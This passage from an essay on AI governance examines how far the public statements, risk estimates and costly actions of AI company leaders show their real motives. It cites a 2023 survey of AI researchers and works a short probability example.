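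If power over AI ends up in few hands, the aims of today's developers matter a great deal. In public, they support sharing AI's benefits widely and reducing its risks. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

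AI researchers are worried too, though most are hopeful. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and about two thirds thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

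Such statements are weak evidence of motives, because a selfish executive has almost as much reason to make them as a sincere one. They attract idealistic staff, reassure regulators and make the product sound powerful. If 95% of sincere leaders and 80% of insincere ones would say they want to benefit humanity, an observer who thought a leader 50% likely to be sincere should raise that to only 54% after hearing the leader say it.

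A high estimate of the risk is just as ambiguous. A leader who sees a 25% chance of disaster and builds AI anyway may believe that others would build it more recklessly, may think the benefits are worth the risk, or may not really believe the estimate. Employees' views also come from a self-selected group, since people who find the work unacceptable tend to leave, as Jacob Coxon did, or never apply. Even if we know that someone sincerely wants to benefit humanity, we still don't know what they consider a benefit, or whether they would change their mind if they turned out to be wrong.

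What people spend or give up is better evidence of their priorities than what they say. Anthropic gave up revenue when it delayed its training run. Greg Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence but donated to a network that wants light regulation. Yet both acted under pressure from rivals, investors and officials, and might act differently without it. Someone who cuts corners in a race might be generous after winning it. People might also behave well only while others can still replace them.
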